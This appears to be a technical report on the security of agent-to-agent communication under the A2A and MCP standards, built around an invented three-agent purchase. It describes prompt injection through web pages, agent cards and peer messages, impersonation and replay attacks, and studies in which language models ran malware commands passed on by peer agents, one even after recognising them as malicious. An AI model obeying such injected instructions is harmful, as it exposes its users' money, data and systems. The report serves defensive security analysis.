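# Unsecured communication between AI agents and the risks of trusting peers in a web of trust

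## Agents, channels and trust between peers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as searching a database, sending an email, running code or paying an invoice. Early agents mostly took instructions from one person and data from software that person had chosen. Many now also deal with other agents, often run by other companies, that give them tasks, return results and recommend further agents. Whether this is safe depends on what an agent can find out about a message before acting on it. Over many channels it can find out very little, sometimes not even who sent the message. An attacker who deceives one agent can use other agents' trust in it to reach them too.

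### What agents send one another

The word "agent" is older than language models. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any autonomous software that perceives its environment through inputs and acts on it through outputs to reach set goals, a definition that covers much ordinary software. In the agents discussed here, a language model makes the choices. A language model by itself only produces text, but function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, lets a program act on that text. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model writes a call in that format, and the surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model as text.

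An agent's model reads the text in its context before it writes its next step. This text includes the user's request, the output of tools and messages from peers, which are other agents that send messages to this one or receive them from it. An ordinary program can keep commands and data in separate slots, but a language model receives both as text in the same context. This makes it possible to attack the model with a prompt injection, which is text that the model should treat as data but obeys as an instruction. For example, a web page that an agent has to summarise might contain a line telling it to forward the user's mail to a certain address. The injection works if the agent forwards the mail.

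Older systems made this distinction more clearly. According to Ehtesham and colleagues, the message languages KQML (1993) and FIPA-ACL (2000) labelled each message with the kind of act it performed, such as telling, asking, requesting or refusing. FIPA-ACL also attached formal conditions to each label, and was so complex that it was used mostly in academic and defence projects. Agents now mostly write to one another in plain language, and the receiving model has to work out whether a sentence is a request, a report or neither.

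The traffic has some structure all the same. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, lists four objects in the leading standard for agent-to-agent messages:

- an Agent Card, in which an agent describes itself: its name, its skills, its address and how to log in;
- a message, made up of text, files or structured data;
- a task, a piece of work with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed";
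- an artifact, the thing that the task produced, for instance a report or a list.

Agents also exchange information without addressing each other. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) count shared persistent memory among the defining features of these systems. One agent may write a note to a shared store that another reads and acts on a week later, and for security purposes that note is a message.

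### Channels, hardened and otherwise

A channel is any path by which content from one agent reaches another. In a direct call, one agent opens a connection to the other's address, and the other may answer immediately. For longer tasks, Ghumare explains, the caller can check the task's status repeatedly, keep a stream open, or register a webhook, which is a web address of its own where the other agent sends updates. Agents can also communicate through a message queue, which is a program that stores messages until the receiver collects them, through files or databases that several agents can write to, or through public boards where anyone can post.

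These channels differ in whom the receiver can verify. On a direct call, the two ends can verify each other with passwords, keys and certificates, the ordinary tools of the web. An agent that reads from a queue, a shared folder or a board can verify only the queue, folder or board itself. Unless the message carries some proof of origin, the agent knows only that someone with permission to write put it there, and on a public board everyone has that permission.

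An unhardened channel lacks at least one of four protections: authentication of the sender, protection of the message's integrity, protection against replay (an attacker resending an old, valid message), and a check on what the sender may ask for. Developers can create one by accident. The JavaScript sample server in Ghumare's guide runs with authentication switched off, which is fine for a demonstration on one's own machine but risky if a copy ends up on the internet. With webhooks, the standard explicitly allows an agent to deliver the same notice twice, so a receiver that treats each notice as new will act twice. Receivers also have to check that each notice refers to a task they started.

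### What MCP and A2A do, and how widely companies use them

Two open standards dominate this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical link and A2A as the horizontal one. In an example from AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, a customer-support agent fetches an account history through MCP, then uses A2A to pass the case to a billing agent authorized to issue a refund. The billing agent reaches the payment system through MCP.

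*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) breaks an exchange into steps. The client, the agent that wants something done, fetches the remote agent's card, usually from a fixed path on that agent's web domain. The card lists the skills the remote agent offers and the login methods it accepts. The client then logs in and sends its message. The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task, which it can pause if it needs more information or a credential, and finally returns its results, called artifacts. The remote agent stays opaque throughout, meaning that the client sees none of its reasoning, memory or tools. This is deliberate, because companies want to cooperate without exposing their internals, but it also means that the client cannot see where a result came from.

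MCP is heavily used. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits in December 2025. By July 2026, the figure was above 400 million according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and close to half a billion according to the project's own release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly. Actual calls have also grown. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP reached 98 times their January level by August. The foundation, which hosts both standards, does not give the number of calls.

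A2A's use is less well documented. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) claimed more than 150 supporting organisations in April, up from about 50 a year before, and the project was still quoting "over 150" in late August. An organisation can support a standard without running much on it, but A2A does have real deployments. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) names Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia uses A2A to pass work to agents inside apps, and the large cloud providers have built support into their platforms. However, TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* cites the consultancy Emerton Data, which uses MCP heavily but A2A only a little so far, and whose clients are still building agents for single tasks. Traffic between agents of different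 companies is probably still small compared with traffic between agents and tools.

The field is not quite settled. A Salesforce executive told TechTarget he was surprised by how quickly the industry aligned on the two standards, but *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) quotes a Forrester analyst who describes a "land grab". Another protocol for finding agents and tools launched in the summer of 2026.

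MCP and A2A define how an agent presents a credential, but not which agents to trust. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article on running agents at scale, the security chief Kevin Paige compares both standards to a dial tone, since they connect the call without establishing who has the right to make it. Each company has to decide for itself which agents get credentials, what those credentials permit and which agents may talk to which.

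### A purchase with three agents

The rest of this report uses one example. A company that makes pumps needs 500 bearings. An employee tells the company's purchasing assistant, an AI agent, to buy them for no more than 5,000 euros. The assistant has no bearing suppliers on record, so it sends a task over A2A to a supplier-search agent run by another firm. The search agent reads suppliers' websites and catalogues and returns a list of offers with prices and bank details. The assistant picks an offer for 4,200 euros, records it in an order file that several of the company's agents share, and sends a payment request to a payment agent. The payment agent belongs to the company's finance department and can move money from its account.

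Companies are building systems much like this invented example. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Google Cloud and PayPal are working on purchases in which shopping and merchant agents interact over A2A, with a separate protocol, AP2, for authorizing the payment.

### Four questions about a message

The payment agent now receives an instruction to pay 4,200 euros to a specified account for 500 bearings. It could ask four questions about this message.

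**Authentication** is checking who sent a message. Typically the sender shows that it holds a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that only the purchasing assistant should have. Passing this check does not guarantee that the payment agent received the text the assistant wrote. If the assistant only attaches a password to its request, a queue or gateway that handles the message on the way can change the account number and leave the password intact.

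**Integrity** means that a message has not been altered since it was sent. A digital signature over the whole text would expose the changed account number. But an intact message can come from the wrong party, since an attacker can validly sign his own forgery. The second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a valid signature on an Agent Card shows that the card is intact, and that the client must then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. An intact message can also be old. If the payment agent keeps no record of what it has already paid, a copy of yesterday's genuine request will make it pay again.

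Authorization is checking whether a sender may ask for a particular action. Suppose the supplier-search agent sends the payment agent a request for a deposit of 500 euros, with a valid signature under its own name. The signature shows who sent the request and that it wasn't altered, but the payment agent should still refuse, because the job of finding suppliers doesn't include a right to the company's money. Under the A2A rules that Ghumare describes, knowing a task's identifier should not by itself give a caller access to the task, and agents must not assume that a credential obtained for one step covers the next. The security vendor Identra, in *What is the A2A protocol?*, also warns against assuming that A2A passes a user's permissions to the next agent.

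**Is the content true and safe?** The search agent is authorized to send the purchasing assistant a list of offers, but the list may include a supplier that does not exist or text that the assistant's model will treat as an instruction. Identra notes that an authenticated agent can still send a malicious result. A signature does not help here because it does not show whether the signed content is true. Provenance, a record of where content first came from that is kept as it passes between agents, helps somewhat. Without this record, the assistant sees only that an offer came from the search agent, even if a stranger's website supplied all of the text.

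The questions come apart in the other direction too. An anonymous note on a public board may contain an accurate price.

Authentication is harder when the parties have never met. The purchasing assistant can check a signature against a key, but it also needs a way to establish whose key it is. One solution is a central authority that certifies everyone. Another is a web of trust, a decentralized scheme in which participants vouch for one another's keys and each decides whose vouching to accept. The email encryption program PGP made this idea well known in the 1990s. If the pump company accepts the vouching of a trade association that has vouched for the search firm's key, the assistant can recognise the search firm's messages without any earlier contact. The association acts as an introducer, a participant whose vouching others accept, and each participant sets its own rule for how many introducers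 it needs. Accepting a stranger because someone already trusted accepts them is called transitive trust. However, the association has vouched only that the key belongs to the firm. It may have checked this carefully without knowing whether the firm's search results are any good, let alone whether its agent should be able to order a payment.

### Where an attacker can enter

Even if the employee is honest and the three agents work as their developers intended, an attacker can exploit the purchase in several ways.

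| Point of entry | What the attacker can do there | What the receiver needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| The search agent's card | Publish an imitation that leads to the attacker's address, or write instructions into the description of a skill | Who published the card; whether its text is safe |
| An introducer | Persuade a trusted party to vouch for the attacker's key | How carefully that party checks, and what exactly it vouches for |
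| The connection between two agents | Alter a message, or record it and send it again | Integrity; whether the message is new |
| A supplier's website | Post false bank details, or hide instructions for whichever agent reads the page | Whether the content is true and safe; its provenance |
| The search agent itself | Take it over, or run it dishonestly from the start | Whether the content is true and safe, since the sender is genuine |
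| The shared order file | Change the account number after the assistant has chosen an offer | Who wrote the entry, and whether it has changed since |
| The payment agent's address | Send a payment request directly | Who is asking, and whether they may |
| The assistant's webhook | Post a false notice that the payment went through | Who sent the notice; whether the task exists |

Ghumare cites work by the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes both tricks with the card. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker puts instructions in the card's description, which carries them into the client's prompt.

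The supplier's website is probably the easiest of these entry points to use. An attacker needs no key and no access to any agent, only a web page that the search agent will read. The search agent then includes the false account number in its genuine reply, and the assistant copies it into a genuine request for payment. Nobody alters either message on the way. The request is for 4,200 euros, which is within the assistant's spending limit of 5,000 euros.

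## How agents identify one another and how impostors get in

Putting false bank details on a supplier's website works without impersonation, but most other attacks on the purchase need an impostor. The attacker poses as the search agent or the purchasing assistant, or gets a forged or altered message accepted as coming from one of them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls this class "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" and lists it as ASI07 in its top ten for agentic applications. How hard it is to impersonate an agent depends on what two agents check when they connect, and A2A leaves many of those checks to developers.

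### An A2A connection, step by step

Suppose the purchasing assistant is contacting the supplier-search agent for the first time, and starts by fetching that agent's card from the search firm's web domain. Specification.website's *A2A agent cards* requires a card to list the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills, along with at least one address and the protocol it uses. Login methods and signatures are optional, so a card with neither is still valid.

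If the assistant fetches the card over an encrypted connection, it can verify that the domain's server supplied the text but not that the text is true, because the publisher fills in every field. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, describes this self-written document as the sole trust anchor for everything the client does afterwards.

The assistant next reads the login requirements. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that the project reuses the web's existing security tools. The options are API keys, ordinary HTTP logins, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS. An API key is a fixed secret. With OAuth 2.0, a separate authorization server issues a token that carries certain permissions and usually expires. Keys and tokens are normally bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them.

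Then the assistant opens a connection to the address in the card. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encryption in production and recommends version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that also encrypts ordinary web browsing. During the TLS handshake, the server presents a certificate from an authority the client trusts and shows that it holds the matching private key. Clients should check this certificate, according to Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*. This check confirms that the client has reached the domain named in the card. But if a false card names the attacker's domain, the certificate will still be valid and the assistant will have an encrypted connection to the attacker. Ordinary TLS also does not identify the client to the server.

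Finally the assistant sends its task, with the credential in a header of the web request. The body holds a message identifier, a role ("user" or "agent") and the content, but nothing that identifies the sender, so the search agent has to rely on the credential. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* quotes the rule that servers must authenticate every request against the requirements declared in their own card. This does little to protect an agent whose card declares none. The specification also requires an authorization check on every request, but lets each agent's developers decide who may do what. Its own protections are transport encryption and card signing, so the message carries no signature.

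If the search takes hours, the search agent reports back to the assistant's webhook. The search agent must include whatever credentials the assistant specified when it registered the webhook, and the assistant must check them. However, the registration requires only a web address. If the assistant's developers leave out the credentials, the assistant has nothing to check, and anyone who learns the address can report that the search is finished.

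Developers do not reliably follow even the simple rules. For *The A2A Standard* (2026), API Evangelist probed the reachable hosts in its catalogue of 22,341 web services and found 65 Agent Cards. A client that follows the specification could read ten of them. The others had fields in the wrong format or were not at the standard path. The survey did not measure how many agents accept requests without a login. But a client must tolerate malformed cards to communicate with the other 55 agents, which makes it harder to check cards strictly.

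### What a card signature adds

A signature can show who published a card. The publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, so that copies with the same content produce the same bytes. It then signs those bytes and attaches the signature to the card. The client rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature against the publisher's key. According to *card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, one advantage over TLS is that the signature stays with the card, so the client can still check it after the card has been cached or passed through a registry.

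Signing a card is optional, however. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a vendor of web gateways, says the rule is for clients to verify signatures when they are present. An attacker who copies the search agent's card can therefore delete the signature. The assistant will catch this only if its developers have set it to refuse unsigned cards, at least those that claim to come from firms known to sign theirs.

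The client also needs the right key to check the signature. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a verifier that fetches the key from a web address supplied with the signature. If the client accepts any address, an attacker can sign a false card with his own key and supply that key's address, and the signature will pass the check. Lotfi and colleagues list the lack of a trust model for these keys as one of A2A's flaws. In a related proposal for signed skill descriptions, they would forbid clients from relying on a key address supplied by the card and would require keys from sources the client's operator has configured. The operator also has to decide which signers and algorithms to accept and how to handle withdrawn keys.

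### MCP logins after the July 2026 revision

MCP has a login procedure built on OAuth. The client looks up a metadata document that names the authorization server for the tool it wants to use. It registers with that server, obtains approval and receives a short code, which it exchanges for a token. It then sends the token with its requests to the tool's server.

An agent with many tools deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can exploit confusion between them. Suppose the payment agent logs in to its bank and also to a currency-rate service that belongs to the attacker. If the agent loses track of which server sent a code, it may send the bank's code to the attacker's server. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that under the July 2026 revision, a client must check the issuer if the response includes one, so the rule doesn't protect a bank whose server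 omits it. The revision also reinforces an existing rule that client credentials be used only with the authorization server that issued them. A client that registers itself automatically must now state whether it is a web or native application, because the appropriate checks differ.

The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that has to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Removing the session identifier probably helps, because attackers could steal it. But they can also steal or guess a handle, and the model itself writes the text of tool arguments. The server should check that the agent presenting a handle is the one that received it.

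### The Ariel University study

Much of the concrete evidence on impostors comes from Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, a single-author preprint from Ariel University in Israel. It covers three systems through which agents buy and pay:

- CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and makes payments on the Solana blockchain;
- Fetch.ai's uAgents, a Python framework whose agents look up each other's addresses in a central registry called the Almanac;
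- AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, in which signed records called mandates document the user's intent, the cart and the payment.

Louck reports 33 structural flaws, with 11 in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. Louck calls an attack structural if, whichever language model the platform uses, some way of carrying it out succeeds with probability 1. The attacker may run a rogue service, read network traffic or logs, or send several requests at once. A better model would not help, because these attacks do not depend on persuading the model of anything.

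The study's main result, a 100% success rate in every case Louck measured live, follows almost directly from this definition. The rate applies to an attacker who already holds the necessary position. To redirect uAgents traffic, for example, an attacker must control the registry, or the internet's naming or routing systems for the registry's domain, and few attackers do.

The count of 33 also needs some care. One entry is a chain of three others. Another is a bug in uAgents that gives the owner one wallet key but saves a different one, so the owner loses access to the money after a restart, with no attacker involved. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems. For 13 of the 14 AP2 flaws, the proof is an analysis of code from a sample Python implementation. Three of these flaws do not occur in the Go sample. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the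 AP2 reports on grounds of tier, and the other two companies had not responded when the preprint appeared.

This still leaves a useful collection of real mistakes, several of which would let an attacker into the bearing purchase.

### Impostors in the bearing purchase

The simplest way to impersonate an agent is to put its name in a message. Suppose the payment agent identifies senders by a field in the message and pays whenever that field contains "purchasing assistant". Anyone who can send the agent a message can fill in that field. A2A avoids this by keeping identity out of the message body, but Louck found a sender field in uAgents that an attacker can forge, and a gap in the AP2 specification that lets an implementation trust the email address in a request without checking that it belongs to the caller.

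None of the five merchant operations in AP2's Python sample, including the one that completes a checkout, required the caller to authenticate. Louck confirmed this on a running server, which replied normally to a client with no credentials. Another part of the sample issued payment credentials to anyone who presented a valid mandate, without checking that the caller was the payment processor. The Go sample checks the caller against a list at this step, so the omission in the Python sample was an oversight rather than a decision by the protocol's designers.

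**Look-alike cards** take more preparation. The attacker registers a domain one letter away from the search firm's, copies the firm's card and changes the address. AG2's documentation points out that someone who substitutes a card can also drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. The assistant connects, finds a valid certificate for the attacker's domain and sends its task. If it logs in with a bearer token that the real search agent also accepts, the attacker gets the token too.

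Louck tested the equivalent attack on the real uAgents software package by pointing it at a rogue copy of the Almanac and requesting a victim agent's address. The package did not check for a signature on the registry's response or verify that the address belonged to that agent. It accepted the attacker's address, and a message containing a payment credential was delivered there.

CoralOS has a similar flaw in how it handles payment. When it hires an agent from another server, it requests the payment wallet's address from that server and accepts whatever address comes back. In Louck's test, a rogue server returned an attacker's wallet address, and CoralOS's own code accepted it as the beneficiary. The test did not move money on the blockchain, where Louck had run into limits on test currency.

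An attacker with a **stolen bearer token** can pass for an agent without imitating it. CoralOS identifies each agent by a secret in a web address, and by default its server logs requested addresses. Louck found a secret in the logs 138 milliseconds after a session began, because the agent's process had also printed its settings there. The server accepted the stolen secret and returned its full list of capabilities. System administrators, monitoring companies and cloud log services can often read such logs. If the payment agent worked this way, any of them could pass for the purchasing assistant until the secret changed.

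Credentials can also leak through files. By default, uAgents stores an agent's signing key and wallet key unencrypted in a file in the working directory. Someone who copies the file can sign messages as that agent, and these forgeries pass even a signature check.

The assistant and the payment agent might also communicate through a queue. TLS protects each agent's connection to the queue, but the queue itself handles the message in plain text, so a message altered there can still arrive over two properly encrypted connections. The same applies to a gateway that decrypts traffic to inspect it and to the shared order file.

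*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) builds an attack called agent-in-the-middle on this weakness. The paper models a multi-agent system as a set of agents with different roles and instructions, connected by one-way links that determine which agent receives messages from which. The agents use the messages they receive to turn a query into an output, so an attacker who controls one link can change the output without changing any agent's model or instructions. In the purchase, that link might be the one between the search agent and the assistant. The paper's model leaves out tools and external databases for simplicity, so it is better at showing how a false message changes what agents conclude than how it leads to a payment.

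An attacker can replay a signed message unchanged, and its signature will still be valid. The usual protection is a nonce, a value that the sender uses only once and the receiver remembers. Louck found that the AP2 specification does not enforce fresh nonces. This gap is in the protocol, so no reference implementation corrects it.

AP2's sample code checks whether a payment token is unused, makes the payment and then marks the token as used, with about 70 lines of code between the check and the mark. If two copies of a token arrive together and separate processes handle them, both processes can find the token unused and pay. Louck reproduced the mechanism and ran 200 trials for each set-up. A single process never paid twice. Two processes paid twice in 30% of trials when the gap between check and mark was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. When the two processes started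 simultaneously, they paid twice in every trial. Companies run several processes to handle more traffic, so a payment agent could pass its tests on a developer's laptop and start paying twice after deployment.

### Repairs and what they cost

Each of these failures has a known repair, and most of the repairs are older than AI agents.

| Repair | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
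| Mutual TLS: both sides present certificates | Strangers who call the payment agent directly | Changes in a queue, gateway or shared file | A certificate for every agent, with renewal and withdrawal |
| Signed cards | Altered and imitation cards, if the client insists on a key it already trusts | False claims by the genuine publisher | Agreeing on keys in advance; losing contact with agents that don't sign |
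| Signed messages | Forged and altered messages, even through intermediaries | Copies of genuine messages | Distributing and replacing keys |
| Nonces and timestamps | Replayed messages | Two copies that arrive before the receiver has recorded the first | Accurate clocks and a shared record of recent nonces |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Use before it expires | Frequent renewal, and a halt to work if the issuer is unavailable |

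The repairs work best in combination. In one scheme that Louck describes, the sender signs a hash of the message, the time and a nonce. The receiver checks the signature and rejects any message that is older than 30 seconds or repeats a recent nonce. Because of the time limit, it has to store each nonce for only 30 seconds. Without the signature, an attacker could give an old message a new time and nonce. If the receiver runs as several copies, they have to share their record of nonces, or the attacker can send the replay to a copy that hasn't received the original.

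A company can also tie a token to a key, so a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it. Lotfi and colleagues recommend two existing methods. With mutual TLS, the token works only over a connection that uses the right certificate. With DPoP, an extension of OAuth, the client signs a proof for each request. They also recommend restricting each token to one recipient, so a dishonest search agent cannot use the token it receives from the assistant at the bank.

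All this takes little computing time. Checking a signature took a median of 0.21 milliseconds on Louck's laptop, far less than a trip across a network or a language model's response. The administrative work is the larger burden. Somebody has to issue keys to each agent, replace them on schedule and withdraw them when an agent is retired or breached. The pump company and the search firm also have to agree on whose certificates to accept.

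Louck combined several repairs in a proxy called PCAT, which sits between agents and commerce services and needs no changes to the platforms' code. In the tests it blocked the rogue registry, the false wallet, the calls without a login and the double payments, and it let through all 10,000 harmless requests. These are good results, but Louck wrote both the attacks and the defence. The proxy can check a registry's signature only if the registry signs its answers, and it can only warn about secrets in web addresses. By Louck's count, 14 of the study's flaws are in places the proxy does not cover, including the forged sender field in uAgents, the plain-text key file and AP2's missing nonce check.

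### A genuine peer under an attacker's control

Suppose the attacker breaks into the server that runs the search agent. The agent's card is genuine and its certificate is valid. It signs each message with the right key and adds a fresh nonce. The assistant can run every check in the table and find nothing wrong, because the messages do come from the search firm's agent, and that is all the checks establish.

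Something similar happens when the attacker steals only a key, because, as Louck notes, a signature made with a stolen key still verifies. For registries, the preprint suggests a second signature from the publisher of each entry, which means a thief needs two keys. Its alternative is a public log of what the registry has signed, which gives the owner a chance of noticing a false entry. Neither measure helps against someone who controls the running agent.

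A dishonest peer may be able to defeat A2A's security goals without breaking its rules. Lotfi and colleagues assumed an attacker who is fully authenticated, follows every rule and enables every optional safeguard, including card signatures. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, from which they built a map of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for sequences of permitted messages that defeat one of the specification's security goals. Automated checks left 15 distinct candidates. The researchers confirmed 11 by hand and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. They also confirmed three of the 11 with formal models, but did not attack running agents. The number of flaws the method missed is unknown, and the paper's reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines false alarms with misses, is correct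 only if the method missed none.

One of the 11 flaws involves the identifier that A2A uses to group related tasks into a conversation, called a context. Suppose a competitor of the pump company is also a client of the search agent and learns the identifier of the pump company's conversation. The competitor logs in under its own name and sends a new task in that context. The search agent may then use the pump company's history, including its price limit, to answer the competitor. The competitor's messages also become part of the history that the agent uses for its next answer to the pump company. Lotfi and colleagues blame the specification, which binds tasks to the client that created them but defines no owner for a context.

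The researchers may be reading the specification a little narrowly. Its authorization rules require a check on every request and mention "tasks and other resources", so a careful developer could conclude that the search agent has to refuse the competitor. But the specification does not define who owns a context, and a developer who checks only tasks could reasonably think that is enough. They reported this flaw to the A2A project, whose steering committee has responded and is working with them on it.

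Another flaw is that nobody vouches for the skills listed in a card. An agent can advertise a skill it does not have, accept a task with confidential data, keep the data and return invented results, all while its card's signature remains valid. A further flaw is that when one agent passes work to another, each agent can identify only its immediate caller.

Until the company discovers the break-in, the assistant will keep receiving correctly signed lists of offers containing the attacker's account number. The company can then revoke the search agent's credentials, but this may not take effect at once. Lotfi and colleagues found that a stream opened before the revocation can keep leaking data afterwards, and Louck found that nothing in AP2's sample code checks whether a token has been revoked.

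## Why language models obey messages from other agents

An attacker who controls the search agent can send the purchasing assistant any text under the agent's real name and with a valid signature. If the assistant's language model treats the text only as a list of offers, he can lie about bearings and bank accounts. If the model also follows instructions in the text, he can use the assistant's tools.

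### How a peer's message becomes an instruction

The program around a chat model labels each piece of text it passes to the model, typically as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests, the model's own earlier replies or the results of tools. Model developers train models to give text with some labels more weight, so an order in the system prompt should outrank the same order in a tool result. But this is only a learned tendency, and the label itself does not stop the model from following an order that appears in the wrong place, such as a tool result.

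The usual labels don't include one for a peer, so developers have to pick one of the others. An agent that receives tasks, such as the payment agent, will often get them as user requests. A2A encourages this by giving messages from the client the role "user" even when the client is another agent. An agent that calls a peer, as the assistant calls the search agent, usually gets the reply as a tool result. The same sentence can therefore reach a model as an order or as information, depending on how developers connected the two agents.

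Beyond that, the model can judge a message only by its wording. Suppose the search agent replies that a supplier needs the buyer's order history before it can confirm a price. This could be a fact about the supplier, a reasonable request or an attempt to obtain the order history. A careful employee would ask why anyone needs old orders to price 500 bearings. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, argue that models lack this habit and treat every incoming message as context without checking whether it is reliable.

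Agents delegate work by asking each other to do things, so telling a model to ignore all instructions from peers would not work. A payment agent that never acted on a peer's request would be useless. The model has to judge whether each request fits the peer's role, often with very little information about that role.

### Malware by three routes

The most cited evidence that models are bad at this is *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models would install a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Each model had a tool for running commands on an isolated Linux virtual machine. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several that anyone can download.

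The command reached the model in one of three ways:

- **Direct:** the attacker sends it to the agent as a user would.
- **Document:** the attacker hides it in a file that the agent searches to answer an innocent user's question.
- **Peer:** one agent passes it to a second agent, which has access to the terminal.

The researchers wrote six malicious prompts by combining two messages with three ways of packaging the command. One message uses odd spelling to evade filters and tells the model to run the command immediately, without confirmation. The other tells the model to ignore what it knows about a topic and run the command before answering. In the headline figures, a model counts as vulnerable to a route if at least one of the six prompts worked.

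| Route | Models on which any prompt worked | Model and prompt combinations that worked | Models on which the best single prompt worked | Models affected in an earlier version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) | 16 of 18 | 7 of 17 (41.2%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 14 of 18 | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |
| Peer | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) | 18 of 18 | 14 of 17 (82.4%) |

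One prompt worked through a peer on every model, so the 100% figure does not depend on giving the attacker six chances. But the advantage over a direct attack is smaller than the abstract suggests. In the paper's detailed results, more prompts worked through a peer than directly on six models, the same number on seven, and fewer on five.

Sending the prompts through a peer agent made the most difference on the models that were hardest to attack directly. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six prompts when they came directly and for five when they came through a peer. The count rose from one to four for Claude 4 Sonnet and from zero to four for Llama 4. GPT-4o mini ran the malware for every prompt on every route, so its count could not rise.

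In the earlier version, Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all three routes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen 3 models resisted attacks from a peer agent. Counting a model as vulnerable if any of six prompts succeeded probably explains part of the later rise, but not all of it, because Llama 3.3 refused the direct attack in the earlier version and ran the malware for all six prompts in the later one. Some other detail of the set-up must have a large effect, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage.

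With three of the direct prompts, Llama 3.3 identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

### How much of this is trust in peers?

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply looser rules to them than to people. The system prompts in their appendix make this conclusion less certain. Each prompt describes the agent as a technical assistant that should work "efficiently and securely". The prompt for the agent with the terminal also includes the sentence "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." When this agent runs a command from a peer, it is doing the job its developer described. The prompt doesn't limit which operations a peer may request, and only the word "securely" suggests that the agent should ever refuse.

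The other two prompts are also permissive. They tell the model that user requests, and in one case documents, may contain commands. The researchers deliberately kept all the prompts minimal to measure the caution built into the models, so their results don't show how the same models would behave if a developer had set clear limits.

The comparison has a second problem. On the direct and document routes, the model receives the command alongside strange spelling or a demand to skip confirmation, which are signs of an attack. On the peer route, the second agent receives only the bare command. It may have complied more often because these signs were missing, rather than because the sender was a peer. A fair test would send the same bare command to the same agent, once from a user and once from a peer.

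A smaller experiment suggests that wording and tools matter at least as much as the sender. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only run `ping`, a program that checks whether a computer is reachable, and tested three models. Direct and document attacks still worked on all three, because the models passed along a malicious command attached to the network address. The peer attack failed on all three because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. If models simply trusted peers more, this attack should have worked at least as well as the others. The researchers attributed the failure to the lack of manipulative wording in the peer's message. When they switched the tool to `find`, a file-search program with an option that runs other programs, the peer attack worked on all three models again.

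The study therefore shows that a model will usually run a dangerous command from another agent if its developer has told it to take orders from agents and has given it a powerful tool. This is a narrower finding than a general trust in peers, but many real systems fit that description, and the cause matters little to an attacker. In the bearing purchase, hidden text on a supplier's website might look suspicious to the search agent. If it gets past that agent, the payment agent may see only an ordinary request to pay 4,200 euros to a certain account.

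All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are not estimates for the models of late 2026. The large differences between GPT-4o mini and the two Claude models suggest that training can make a model harder to attack directly. Newer training may not give the same protection against messages from peers, since the Claude models lost most of their advantage when the attack came from a peer.

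### Telling a peer too much

A model can also reveal too much to a peer when nobody is attacking it. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with pairs of agents. One agent, the seeker, needs help with a task. The other, the custodian, holds sensitive information and is supposed to reveal only what the task requires. In one scenario, the seeker is a project manager planning a budget who asks what the team costs. The total payroll answers the question, so a custodian that adds names, salaries and home addresses has revealed too much.

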